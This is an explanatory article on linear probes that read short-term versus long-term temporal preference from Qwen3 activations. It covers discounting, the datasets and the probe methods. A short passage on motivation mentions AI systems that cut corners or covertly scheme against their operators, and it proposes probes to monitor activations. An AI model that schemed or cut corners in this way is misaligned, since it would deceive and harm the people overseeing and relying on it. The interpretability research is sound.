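# Linear probes for short-term and long-term preference in language models

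## Sooner and later rewards, and how a linear probe reads a model

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. When a user asks it whether to take a small sum now or a larger sum later, it produces its answer through billions of arithmetic operations, and the intermediate results may indicate which option the model favors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover such information from those results.

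Most of the direct evidence on probes for short-term and long-term preference comes from two papers. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examined a model with about 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) examined one with about 32 billion. Both models belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Justin Shenk is an author of both papers, so they are not independent confirmation by separate groups. The papers' main probes separated short-term from long-term text with accuracies between 77% and 99%.

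### Choosing between now and later

In economics, an intertemporal choice is a choice between options that differ in both reward and delay. Such choices give evidence of a person's temporal preference, which is how much the value they place on an outcome depends on when it occurs. The time horizon, a separate concept, is the future moment at which the outcomes will count.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues presented their model with two investments, one paying $20,000 in six months and the other $500,000 in ten years. An investor who must show a return within eight months should take the $20,000 however patient she is, because the larger investment will have paid nothing by then. Without the deadline, her choice depends on how heavily she discounts money that arrives in ten years.

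Rios-Sialer and colleagues write the value of an option as its reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay:

V = λ(t) · r

Here r is the reward, t is the delay and λ(t) is the weight. The agent, which can be a person or a machine, chooses the option with the larger V. A patient agent's weight stays close to 1 even for long delays, while an impatient agent's weight drops quickly as the delay grows.

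Two formulas for the weight are common. Exponential discounting removes the same fraction of the remaining value in every unit of time:

V = r · d^t

where d is a number between 0 and 1. With d = 0.995 per day, a reward loses half a percent of its remaining value with each day of waiting. Hyperbolic discounting divides instead:

V = r / (1 + kt)

The number k is the discount rate, and a higher k means less patience.

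The Monetary Choice Questionnaire, a set of 27 choices that psychologists use to estimate k, includes the offer of $55 now or $75 in 61 days. For an agent with k = 0.013 per day, the later sum is worth 75 / (1 + 0.013 × 61), or about $41.80, so the agent takes the $55. With k = 0.004, the later sum is worth about $60.30, so the agent waits. The two options are worth the same when k = (75/55 − 1) / 61, or roughly 0.006, which is the value *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* lists for this item. A k of 0.013 is ordinary. Rios-Sialer and colleagues quote it as the rate for people who did not use drugs in a 1999 study by Kirby, Petry and Bickel, compared with about 0.025 for heroin-dependent patients.

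A single answer shows only whether a person's k is above or below 0.006. The questionnaire narrows the range by including items with other thresholds. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition* describes a nine-item version whose thresholds run from 0.00016, for a choice between $54 today and $55 in 117 days, to 0.25. The method assumes that a person's answers are consistent. If someone chooses to wait on one item but not on another with the same threshold, their answers don't give a clear estimate of k.

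The two formulas can predict different choices when both rewards are delayed by the same amount. If the offer is moved back a year, it becomes $55 in 365 days or $75 in 426 days. At k = 0.013 the hyperbolic values are about $9.60 and $11.50, so the agent who would not wait 61 days from today would now wait the extra 61 days for the $75. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because adding the same delay to both rewards leaves the ratio of their values unchanged. People show such reversals, which is one reason psychologists tend to use the hyperbolic formula to describe human choices. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the formula fits language models. A k computed from a model's answers therefore summarises those answers, and need not correspond to any quantity inside the model.

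### What there is to read inside a model

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied, has 36 layers and uses 2,560 numbers per vector. The larger Qwen3-32B has 64 layers.

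A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a correction and adds it, so that

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running total, a vector of numbers that the model keeps for each token. It starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Here, an activation means the vector the model holds for one token at one layer.

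One 166-token prompt that Rios-Sialer and colleagues analyzed in detail produces almost 6,000 activations across 36 layers, or some 15 million numbers. To read a preference from these activations, a researcher has to choose a layer and a token. The choice of token matters because information in these models flows only forwards through the text. An activation at the word "now" in "$55 now or $75 in 61 days" therefore cannot reflect the later offer. An activation at the last token can reflect the whole prompt.

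### A weighted sum and a threshold

A linear probe takes one activation h and computes

sign(w · h + b)

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of h. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive total, including b, gives the label "long-term" and a negative total gives "short-term". In a toy model with three numbers per activation, let h = (2, −1, 4), w = (0.5, 1, −0.25) and b = 0.2. The products are 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −1. Adding b gives −0.8, so the probe returns "short-term". The calculation is the same for an activation with 2,560 entries.

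Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space with one dimension per vector entry, and the probe divides this space in two with a flat boundary. The weights w point at right angles to the boundary, toward the long-term side. This is the probe direction, and how far an activation lies along it determines the label.

Researchers fit w and b on examples with known labels, then test the probe on held-out examples. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced these classifiers as "probes" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure without altering what they measure. Their networks classified images, and their probes could have more than two labels, but they used the same weighted sum plus a constant. Fitting a probe by the usual method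 is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

A more powerful classifier would often score higher than a linear probe, but its score would be weaker evidence about the language model. Suppose someone trained a second large neural network to label the activations after the first layer, where the vectors still encode little beyond the words themselves. The second network could learn that "20 years" is a long time and "this quarter" a short one, combine these clues, and compute the right label itself. Its success would then be evidence mostly about its own abilities, and very little about the language model. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so when it succeeds, most of the work of arranging the information must already have been done.

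Even a linear probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations if it has thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would be meaningless. They also fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it had been trained, when all its weights were still random. The random layers alone reduced the probes' error on test images from 8% to 2%. Scrambling an input in the right way can make it easier to classify, so a good probe score does not by itself show that the network learned the property in training.

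### Present, readable, used

Saying that a model "knows" what a successful probe detects conflates three claims: that the information is present in the activations, that a linear probe can read it, and that the model uses it to produce its output.

Showing that information is present is a weak claim, because the information may not be in a usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of the same image file. The bytes contain enough information to establish that there is a lion, but a person on the savannah could act only on the photograph. The formal version is a theorem called the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. Each layer of their image networks works only from what the previous layers supply, so information about the picture can shrink from layer to layer but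 never grow.

The theorem has an odd consequence for intertemporal choice. Apart from random sampling of words, a fixed model's answer depends only on the prompt, so in the strict sense the prompt contains all the information about which reward the model will pick before the first layer runs. But nobody could work out the choice from the words without running the model or something equivalent to it.

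Saying that information is linearly readable is a stronger claim than saying it is present. Linear readability can increase even where the amount of information cannot. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error on images outside the training set fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the deepest point they measured. The layers had rearranged the information about the pictures, without adding any, so that a weighted sum could pick out the category more often.

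Seven years later, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to look for dates and places in Llama-2, an older family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of 37,539 historical figures through the models, saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, and fitted a weighted sum to the year of death. They left out the threshold because the target was a number, not a label. On names not used in fitting, the predictions for the largest model accounted for about 84% of the variation in death years and about 89% of the variation in the release dates of songs, films and books. Nonlinear probes with 256 artificial neurons were not noticeably better, which is good evidence that the dates were available in linear form.

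A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about what the model itself represents. Gurnee and Tegmark give the example of a model that stores only which country a place is in, with a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude, add the results, and predict latitudes rather well. The latitudes would then be in the probe's weights, not in the model. To test for this, they fitted probes with whole countries left out. They scored each prediction by the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than the prediction for the place itself, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the score worsened from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out, and plots showed the missing countries in roughly the right relative position but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that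 the model has its own features for location.

Date probes also differ from preference probes. A model may represent the year Cleopatra died without that affecting whether it recommends saving or spending. The 2023 work established for the later studies that researchers can recover a time-related quantity by taking a weighted sum of the values in a residual stream.

Whether the model uses such a quantity is a question about cause, and no accuracy figure can settle it. An activation might reveal that the sooner reward came first in the list of options while the order made no difference to the answer. Mráz and Shenk accordingly treat their accuracies as evidence that the contrast is linearly accessible, and make causal claims only on the basis of experiments that alter the activations. There are two common ways to do this:

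- In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces an activation with the one from another prompt, and measures how far the output changes.
- In activation steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs, h ← h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and its sign decides whether the push is towards the long-term or the short-term side.

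Patching tests whether the activation at some location affects the answer. Steering tests whether a particular direction does, such as the one a probe has found. Even when either test shows an effect, the activation or direction may also carry information besides temporal preference.

### Why anyone wants to read this preference

People ask language models about savings, medical treatment, careers and investments, all of which can involve giving something up now for a benefit later. A model that consistently favoured either sooner or later rewards would pass that preference on in its advice, possibly to many people, even if no single answer looked wrong. Mráz and Shenk give such advice as one reason for their work, and safety questions in long-horizon planning as another.

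The second reason is that some models act as well as advise. An agent that writes software or manages a project over many steps repeatedly has to choose between a quick fix and work that brings benefits later. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that short-term and long-term focus carry different dangers. A short-sighted system may cut corners, while a system that can scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims its operators do not share, is more worrying if it can do so over a long period.

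One could ask the model what it prefers or give it the questionnaire. The answers are easy to collect but can depend on incidental details of presentation. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that, with certain deadlines in the prompt, their model mostly picked whichever investment was listed first. They suggest monitoring the activations during use and intervening if these drift. A probe could be used for this monitoring, provided that its "long-term" label tracks what the model prefers and not just what the text it is processing describes.

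## What a "short-term" or "long-term" label refers to

Before researchers train a probe, they label each example "short-term" or "long-term". The label can describe any of four things:

- The text horizon is how far ahead the words in front of the model look. "Technologies that matter in 20 years" is long-term text, whoever wrote it.
- The imposed horizon is the moment by which the prompt demands a result, such as a deadline of eight months.
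- The choice is the option the model is about to pick, the sooner one or the later one.
- The discount rate is the model's k, which summarises how steeply it discounts delayed rewards across many choices.

The text horizon, the imposed horizon and the choice can each take a value on one prompt, and those values often disagree.

### Prompts on which the labels disagree

In one example that Mráz and Shenk give from their training data, the prompt is a question about what to consider when developing a roadmap. They gave the model the answer "What position we want in 10 years" to read, which is called teacher forcing, and recorded its activations. They did the same with an answer about what the team could deliver in the next 30 days. The ten-year answer has a long text horizon, so its label is "long-term". But the prompt sets no deadline, and the model didn't choose between the answers. If it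 had been allowed to choose, it might have chosen the 30-day answer, and the labels would have been the same.

A text can have a short or long time horizon even when it offers no choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues showed Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 one goal at a time and asked whether the goal was short-term or long-term. In one pair, the goals were to cook a warm dinner for the family and to become a top chef in the city. The model classified 160 of 200 such pairs correctly. This requires information about how long things take, but the model could do equally well whether it tended to recommend quick results or slow ones.

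The investment prompt from the previous section has no single text horizon, because it describes both $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. In a case study, Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the model chose the $500,000 when the prompt had no deadline and the $20,000 when they added an eight-month deadline. A probe that distinguished these two prompts might be detecting either the deadline or the coming choice, since both changed at once. The switch to the $20,000 also isn't evidence of a high discount rate, because a patient investor with that deadline would make it too. The effect may be unreliable, since in another example in the paper, the model chose the $500,000 in response to what appears to be the same eight-month prompt.

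A model's choice can differ from the preference expressed in a text even when the model wrote the text itself. In another experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin-dependent patient and to reason briefly before choosing between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. The model wrote that it would prefer the $14 because it could use the money for immediate needs, but its final answer was "later". A probe that correctly labeled this reasoning "short-term" would get the choice wrong.

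### From readable text to a leaning

Someone who hears that a probe is 99% accurate may reason like this:

1. The probe separates the activations of short-term text from those of long-term text.
2. So the model represents the difference between short-term and long-term.
3. So the probe shows which way the model leans.

The accuracy figure shows that the probe can separate short-term texts from long-term ones. Whether this also means that the model represents the difference depends on what the probe detects. If the long-term texts all contain the word "years", the probe may be detecting only that word. If researchers test for such shortcuts and rule them out, they can reasonably say that the model represents the difference, in the modest sense that its activations carry the information in linear form.

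When the labels describe the text horizon, a probe's high accuracy doesn't show which way the model leans. In both studies, each question in the probes' training data supplied one short-term and one long-term example, so half the labels were "long-term" whatever the model preferred. Two models could understand text equally well but have opposite preferences, one always choosing the sooner option and the other always the later. Both would be given the same texts with the same labels, and their probes could both score 99%.

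A model's activations could carry some evaluation of the text, such as how likely the model would have been to write it. If a model favoured nearly all the long-term answers in the training set, "long-term text" and "text the model favours" would be almost the same label, and the probe might well have learned to detect the second. Its accuracy could not reveal this. A researcher would have to test the probe on questions where the model favours the short-term answer and see whether it picks out the long-term answer or the favoured one.

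Steering gives better evidence. If adding the probe direction to the residual stream makes the model choose later rewards more often, the direction has some connection with choice. But this doesn't show whether the position of the model's activations along that direction predicts its choices without steering. To show that, researchers need to record activations before the model answers and compare the probe's output with the model's answer. Ideally, the options and the deadline stay fixed while the answers differ.

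Mráz and Shenk do not infer a leaning from accuracy, and they add that their two kinds of answer may differ in more than their horizon.

### Measuring a model's discount rate

Even a probe that predicts choices might not be measuring a stable preference, because the model may not have one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for a discount rate by giving the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model. They trained their probes on a later version of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but did not give it the questionnaire, so the results are only indirect evidence about that model.

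With the default prompt, the models' answers gave a k of 0.0016 to 0.0025 per day, five to eight times lower than the 0.013 for the human controls. At k = 0.0025 a reward loses half its value after 400 days of waiting, and at k = 0.013 after 77. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put the models' rates at three to eight times lower, but the "three" comes from an odd comparison between Qwen3-4B in the role of a heroin patient and people who did not use drugs. The models' answers were also fairly orderly, with 85% to 93% of a model's answers consistent with a single k, compared with 94% to 96% in the human groups.

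A closer test did not support this apparent patience. For each item, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the sooner reward and the delay fixed and varied the later reward, up to 20 times the sooner one, to find the amount at which the answer changed. That amount gives a k for the item, by the same calculation that gave 0.006 for the offer of $55 or $75.

An agent with one hyperbolic discount rate would produce the same k on all 27 items. The models, answering in a single word, produced these:

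| Model and role | k from the questionnaire | Items with a flip point | Median k at the flip points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin patient | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin patient | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 |

Qwen3-4B looks about five times as patient as the human controls on the questionnaire, but somewhat less patient judging by its median discount rate (k) at the flip points. On one item, its k reached 0.66. Assigning the role of a heroin patient raised the median k for the smaller model and lowered it for the larger one.

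The missing flip points for Qwen3-8B are harder to interpret. Rios-Sialer and colleagues count them as extreme impatience, meaning that the model chose the immediate reward even when waiting would have brought 20 times as much. That is hard to reconcile with the same model's patient answers to the original items. Some flip points might instead be missing because of extreme patience. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering in the patient role, it once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately.

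Asking for written reasoning did not make the answers more sensible. With the default prompt, Qwen3-4B had a flip point on 10 items, down from 26. On one of those 10, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 per day. In the patient role, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. Its written reasoning was almost identical both times and included only reasons to take the money now.

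Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that these models lack the coherent preferences that people have. The evidence that the two Qwen3 models lack them is strong, but the comparison with people is weaker because the human figures come from the ordinary questionnaire, where the models also looked fairly orderly. People might also give some strange answers if they went through the search for flip points.

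### Choices under a deadline

The second test did include Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, along with 29 other models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each model a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). They combined these three amounts with ten deadline settings (no deadline, or one of nine from one month to 50 years), two orders for the options, two styles of option label and eight descriptions of the situation, for a total of 960 prompts per model.

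They measured coherence only at deadlines of one, two and five years. At these deadlines the six-month investment pays out in time and the ten-year investment does not, so a coherent agent should always take the $20,000. Other deadlines are less informative. When the deadline is exactly six months or ten years, a model can answer by matching the deadline to the same figure in one of the options. Both investments pay out in time if the deadline is longer than ten years, and neither does if it is shorter than six months.

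The table gives the share of prompts on which four of the models chose the ten-year investment:

| Model | No deadline | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 96% | 47% | 50% | 53% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 55% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 100% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose an investment that could not pay out in time on about half the prompts. The order of the options explains nearly all of this result, because the model mostly picked whichever investment came first. Each deadline had 48 pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the investments. Switching the order changed the model's answer in all 48 pairs at two years, and in all but three at one and five years.

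Labels based on choice also have this problem. Among the two-year prompts, "chose the ten-year investment" applies to almost the same prompts as "read the ten-year investment first". A probe trained on those choices could score very well by detecting the order of the options.

Several commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, were coherent on 95% to 100% of the prompts. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models did this by following a rule of thumb, "under ten years, take the sooner option". Their evidence is that the share choosing the later investment jumps from almost nothing to about 99% at exactly ten years, and that the smaller Claude models become sensitive to order at 20 and 50 years. The jump is weak evidence for a rule of thumb, because the later investment always paid out after ten years. A model that worked out which investment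 would pay out in time would show the same jump. Changing the payout date would distinguish the two explanations.

A model can follow a deadline perfectly and still have no stable preference without one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 100% coherent, but without a deadline it chose the ten-year investment 94% of the time when that option came second and 17% of the time when it came first. The average over both orders, 55%, mostly reflects a tendency to pick the second option, not a mild preference for waiting. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year investment on at least 92% of prompts in either order, so it has a stable default on this kind of question, but it could not apply a deadline of one to five years.

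A model's default choice can be stable without matching its measured discount rate. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers gave a k of 0.0025. At that rate, $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900 today and $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700, so a model discounting at that rate would take the $20,000. Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B chose the $100,000 on 97% of the prompts that offered it. This mismatch doesn't prove that the model is incoherent, because people also tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. But a k measured on offers of $55 or $75 fails to predict what the same model does with $100,000.

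### Results from other models and methods

Mráz and Shenk asked Qwen3-32B a different kind of question. They wrote as a user who had been offered one sum now or another later, and asked "What should I choose?" Before any steering, the model favoured the later sum in 54.7% of 768 answers. That percentage depends heavily on the offers. In an eighth of them the later sum was no larger than the immediate one, and in another eighth it was 100 times as large.

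They also estimated how large the later sum had to be, relative to the immediate one, for the model to be indifferent. The average ratio was 2.67 over delays from one hour to ten years. This ratio is not a discount rate either, because it would imply a different k at each delay, about 0.0046 at one year and one tenth of that at ten years. Mráz and Shenk also note that a larger later sum could sometimes make the model less likely to recommend waiting. And because a user asked for advice, the answers are recommendations. A model might tell a stranger to take the money now for reasons that would not apply to its own plans.

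Doubts about whether models trade off reward against delay go back to older systems. According to *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 compared options by time first and by reward second, so the size of the reward affected its choice only when both options had the same timing. A model that chooses this way would never wait for a later reward, however large, so no finite discount rate describes its behaviour. A statistical model fitted to GPT-3.5's answers nevertheless produced finite rates with fairly narrow 95% confidence intervals, 1.72 to 1.95 for languages whose grammar marks the future weakly and 1.95 to 2.21 for those that mark it strongly. These intervals show how precisely the data determine the rate if the discounting formula is right, so their narrowness is not evidence for the formula itself.

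A more general check is whether a model's choices follow the pattern expected under any kind of discounting: the chance of choosing the later reward should rise with the premium for waiting and fall with the delay. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this in a range of models by fitting the chance of a later choice as a surface over delay and premium. For most of them, including several that reason before answering, the surface did not have the expected shape. This is worse than a poor fit to the hyperbolic formula, because the exponential formula and any other rule that gives later rewards less weight predict the same general shape.

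The instructions in the prompt can also change the measured rate. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a sum in one week and a sum in four weeks, and asked each model at which question it would first switch to the later sum. Because this format allows only one switching point, it cannot reveal the kind of inconsistency that the search for flip points exposed. From each answer they calculated a discount factor, which is the share of its value that a reward keeps over the extra three weeks. The possible values ranged from 0.62 to 0.95.

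They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented. A model that followed both instructions fully would shift its discount factor by 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. GPT-4o tended to discount more steeply even when told to be future-oriented. GPT-4o and a small Llama model also gave scattered answers to the same question. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, whatever role or instruction they received.

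A model's answer may be stable only because the model tends to return a particular number, much as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 tends to pick the first investment. By contrast, Mazyaki and colleagues report that DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini favoured later rewards in the role of a finance minister and sooner ones when the prompt described a national disaster. A good assistant should probably adapt in this way. But these models then have a different discount rate for each role, so a researcher training a probe on the rate would have to specify the instructions she used to measure it.

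## How the probes are built

Both Qwen3 studies trained their probes on the text horizon. This label is easier to obtain than one based on the model's choices or its k, because it requires only a set of questions, each with one short-term and one long-term answer.

### The questions and their labels

Rios-Sialer and colleagues built two sets of 500 questions each. In the explicit set, the answers mention a time frame. For example, one question is "Innovation should aim for", with the answers "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years". The explicit set has 20 questions on each of 25 topics, including hiring and crisis response.

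In the implicit set, the answers suggest a time horizon without using time words. For "Organizational focus should be on", the short-term answer is "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and the long-term answer is "Culture-building and capability development". This set has ten categories of 50 questions each, and each category has its own contrast, such as fixing versus building or harvesting versus cultivating. The probes used 300 of the 500 questions.

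Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the first version of the pairs. Claude and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each pair from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Lexical confounds: the implicit answers should contain no time words, and both answers should use equally complex vocabulary.
- Surface form: the answers should have similar lengths and the same grammatical structure.
- Semantic confounds: the answers should be equally formal, cautious, specific and positive.
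- Content validity: the answers should differ clearly in their horizon and in nothing else.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues revised or discarded pairs with an average score below 3.5. If they averaged over the criteria, a pair with a serious fault could stay in the set, since three scores of 5 and a 1 for vocabulary average to 4. They also seem to have matched the answers only loosely on length. The long-term answer about organizational focus has 43 characters and the short-term one has 32.

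Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that no humans validated the labels. An answer is labeled "long-term" if Claude wrote it as the long-term one and neither model scored the pair badly. Claude was also judging its own work. A wrong label is unlikely for explicit time references such as "this quarter" and "20 years", but some of the implicit contrasts are debatable. The category "preserve versus transform" treats preserving as short-term, although someone who preserves an archive or a forest may be thinking centuries ahead. The researchers could test the labels by showing people both answers unlabeled and asking which one is more long-term. They did check a different dataset by hand, which contains goals such as cooking dinner and becoming a top chef, but they did not train these probes on it.

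Mráz and Shenk used 500 explicit and 300 implicit questions. One implicit question is "When the system fails, the first priority becomes", with a short-term answer about containing the damage and a long-term answer about redesigning the architecture so that the failure does not happen again. They report validating both sets for a clear difference in horizon and a balanced order of presentation.

The two studies may share some or all of this text. Justin Shenk co-wrote both papers, and Mráz and Shenk thank Avigya Paudel, who co-wrote the 4B paper, for help with their data. Each study also has 500 explicit questions, and 300 implicit questions for the probes. But neither paper cites the other, and their printed sample questions differ. *Start here*, an undated guide for volunteers, links to a public code repository under Shenk's name. According to *An Open Safety Project*, another page from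 the same project, a couple of key datasets are still missing from the public material, so outsiders may not be able to compare the two sets line by line.

If the sets are the same, both contain any accidental clues in the wording. Similar accuracies would then show that two models from one family respond alike to the same sentences, but would give little evidence about other sentences.

### Which activation the probe reads

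Each probe example consists of a question and one answer. Both papers mention balancing the order of the two options, but this doesn't affect the probes, because the researchers give the model only one option at a time when they collect the activations.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues put both the question and the answer in the user's message, so the model processed the answer as something a user had written. Qwen3's chat format then adds a few fixed tokens: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. In their first version, the researchers read the activation at the final line break. This token is the same in every prompt, so any information about the answer in its activation must have come from earlier tokens through attention.

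The corrected version finds the marker that ends the user's turn and reads the token just before it, which is the last token of the answer. For the answer "Firefighting and troubleshooting", that token is the end of "troubleshooting".

After this correction, the accuracy at the best layer rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the length of the difference-in-means vector rose from 2.62 to 30.30. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the earlier vector as "essentially normalized noise". That seems too harsh, because a probe could not reach 93% if the activations at the line break carried no information about the answer. The vector's length is also a poor measure of its quality. If all the activations at the line break were ten times smaller, the vector would be ten times shorter but would separate the two kinds of answer equally well.

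The correction also changed what the probe was likely to measure. At the final line break, the model is about to write its reply, so the activation there may contain information about what it will say. The last token of the answer is a better place to read what the user's text means, which made it a sensible choice for detecting the text horizon. A researcher who wanted to predict the model's own choice might have preferred the line break.

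Mráz and Shenk gave Qwen3-32B the question as context and then teacher-forced the answer as its continuation. Qwen3-32B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and they disabled this thinking mode. Their main method averages the activations over all n tokens of the answer:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

They chose the average because they planned to steer the model while it generated text, and they expected a feature of the whole answer to work better for steering than a feature of one token. They also tested the last token alone as a check.

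An average includes tokens that the model reads before the answers diverge. In the roadmap example from the previous section, both answers begin with "What". The model has read the same text in both cases at that point, so the two activations are identical and cannot help the probe. But an average depends less on the final word, which in the explicit set can be a time word such as "days" or "years".

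Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of their model's 36 layers, while Mráz and Shenk used seven of their model's 64 layers, taking every fourth layer from 24 to 48.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, the only type of probe for which Rios-Sialer and colleagues report accuracies, converts the weighted sum into a probability that the answer is long-term:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

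A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%. The standard software finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

½‖w‖² + C · Σ log(1 + e^−y(w · h + b))

where y is +1 for a long-term example and −1 for a short-term one, and Σ means adding up over all the training examples. This sum is small when every example lies far on the correct side of the boundary. The other term, ½‖w‖², is half the sum of the squared weights, and it penalizes large weights. The number C sets the balance between the two. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used C = 0.1, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger.

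The probes needed a penalty on large weights because, with 480 training activations of 2,560 entries each, many boundaries can classify the training data perfectly. Without a penalty, multiplying the weights of any such boundary by ten would reduce the training loss further without changing any labels, so the fitting procedure would never converge.

The penalty also depends on the scale of the activation's entries. Suppose that one entry varies by about 100 across examples and another by about 0.1. The second entry needs a weight 1,000 times as large to have the same effect on the total, and the penalty on that weight is a million times as large. The second entry would then have little effect on the probe's output, even if it were more informative. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore standardized each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They calculated both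 values from the training examples and used them for the test examples too, so the test set did not influence the fitting.

### Difference in means

Mráz and Shenk also fitted logistic regression, but their main probe is simpler. They averaged the activations of the long-term answers, averaged those of the short-term answers, and subtracted:

d = μ_long − μ_short

Finding this direction requires no search. To use it as a classifier, a researcher needs only a threshold for d · h, and the natural choice is halfway between the two means.

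Suppose that activations had only two entries and that there were two questions. The answers to the first question give the points (0, 1) for short-term and (3, 1) for long-term. The answers to the second give (2, 3) for short-term and (5, 3) for long-term. The mean of the long-term points is (4, 2) and the mean of the short-term points is (1, 2), so

d = (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0)

The probe uses only the first entry, and its threshold is 2.5, halfway between the means. It labels all four points correctly, since 3 and 5 are above 2.5 and 0 and 2 are below it.

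A third question that continues the pattern has a short-term answer at (4, 5) and a long-term answer at (7, 5). The probe labels both "long-term". The direction (3, 0) is exactly the difference between the two answers to any one question, but the first entry also grows from question to question, and the probe does not distinguish this growth from a longer horizon.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also computed a difference in means, but used it for steering. They computed it from all 300 implicit questions, including those held out to test the logistic regression probes, so the 99.2% is not the accuracy of this direction. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the steering vector as the logistic regression probe's weights, which would usually be a different direction.

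### Whitening

In the example, subtracting the second entry from the first corrects the probe's mistake. The result is −1 for every short-term answer and 2 for every long-term answer, including the answers to the third question. Whitening is a way to find such corrections automatically.

The method starts from the covariance matrix Σ, which shows how much each entry of the activations varies and how strongly each pair of entries varies together. (Σ here is a matrix, not the summation sign in the logistic regression formula.) Whitening stretches and rotates the activations so that, in the training data, they vary equally in every direction and no two entries are correlated. Directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons, such as the subject of the question, then have less influence on the probe.

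For a difference-in-means probe, whitening the activations has the same effect as replacing d with Σ⁻¹d, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the four training points, the first entry has a variance of 3.25, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The calculation is

Σ⁻¹d = (1/2.25) · (1 · 3 − 1 · 0, −1 · 3 + 3.25 · 0) ≈ (1.33, −1.33)

The new direction gives the two entries equal and opposite weights, so the probe effectively subtracts the second from the first. With the threshold halfway between the means, the probe correctly labels the answers to all three questions.

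Standardizing each entry separately would not have achieved this, because the entries would still be correlated. Whether logistic regression finds the better direction depends on its penalty. Its weights point almost along (3, 0) with a very strong penalty and almost along (1, −1) with a very weak one.

Real activations make the inverse harder to compute. Mráz and Shenk had 800 training examples with several thousand entries each, so there are many directions in which the training data do not vary at all. A matrix with such directions has no inverse. They therefore used a regularized version:

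Σ_reg = Σ + 10⁻² · σ̄² · I

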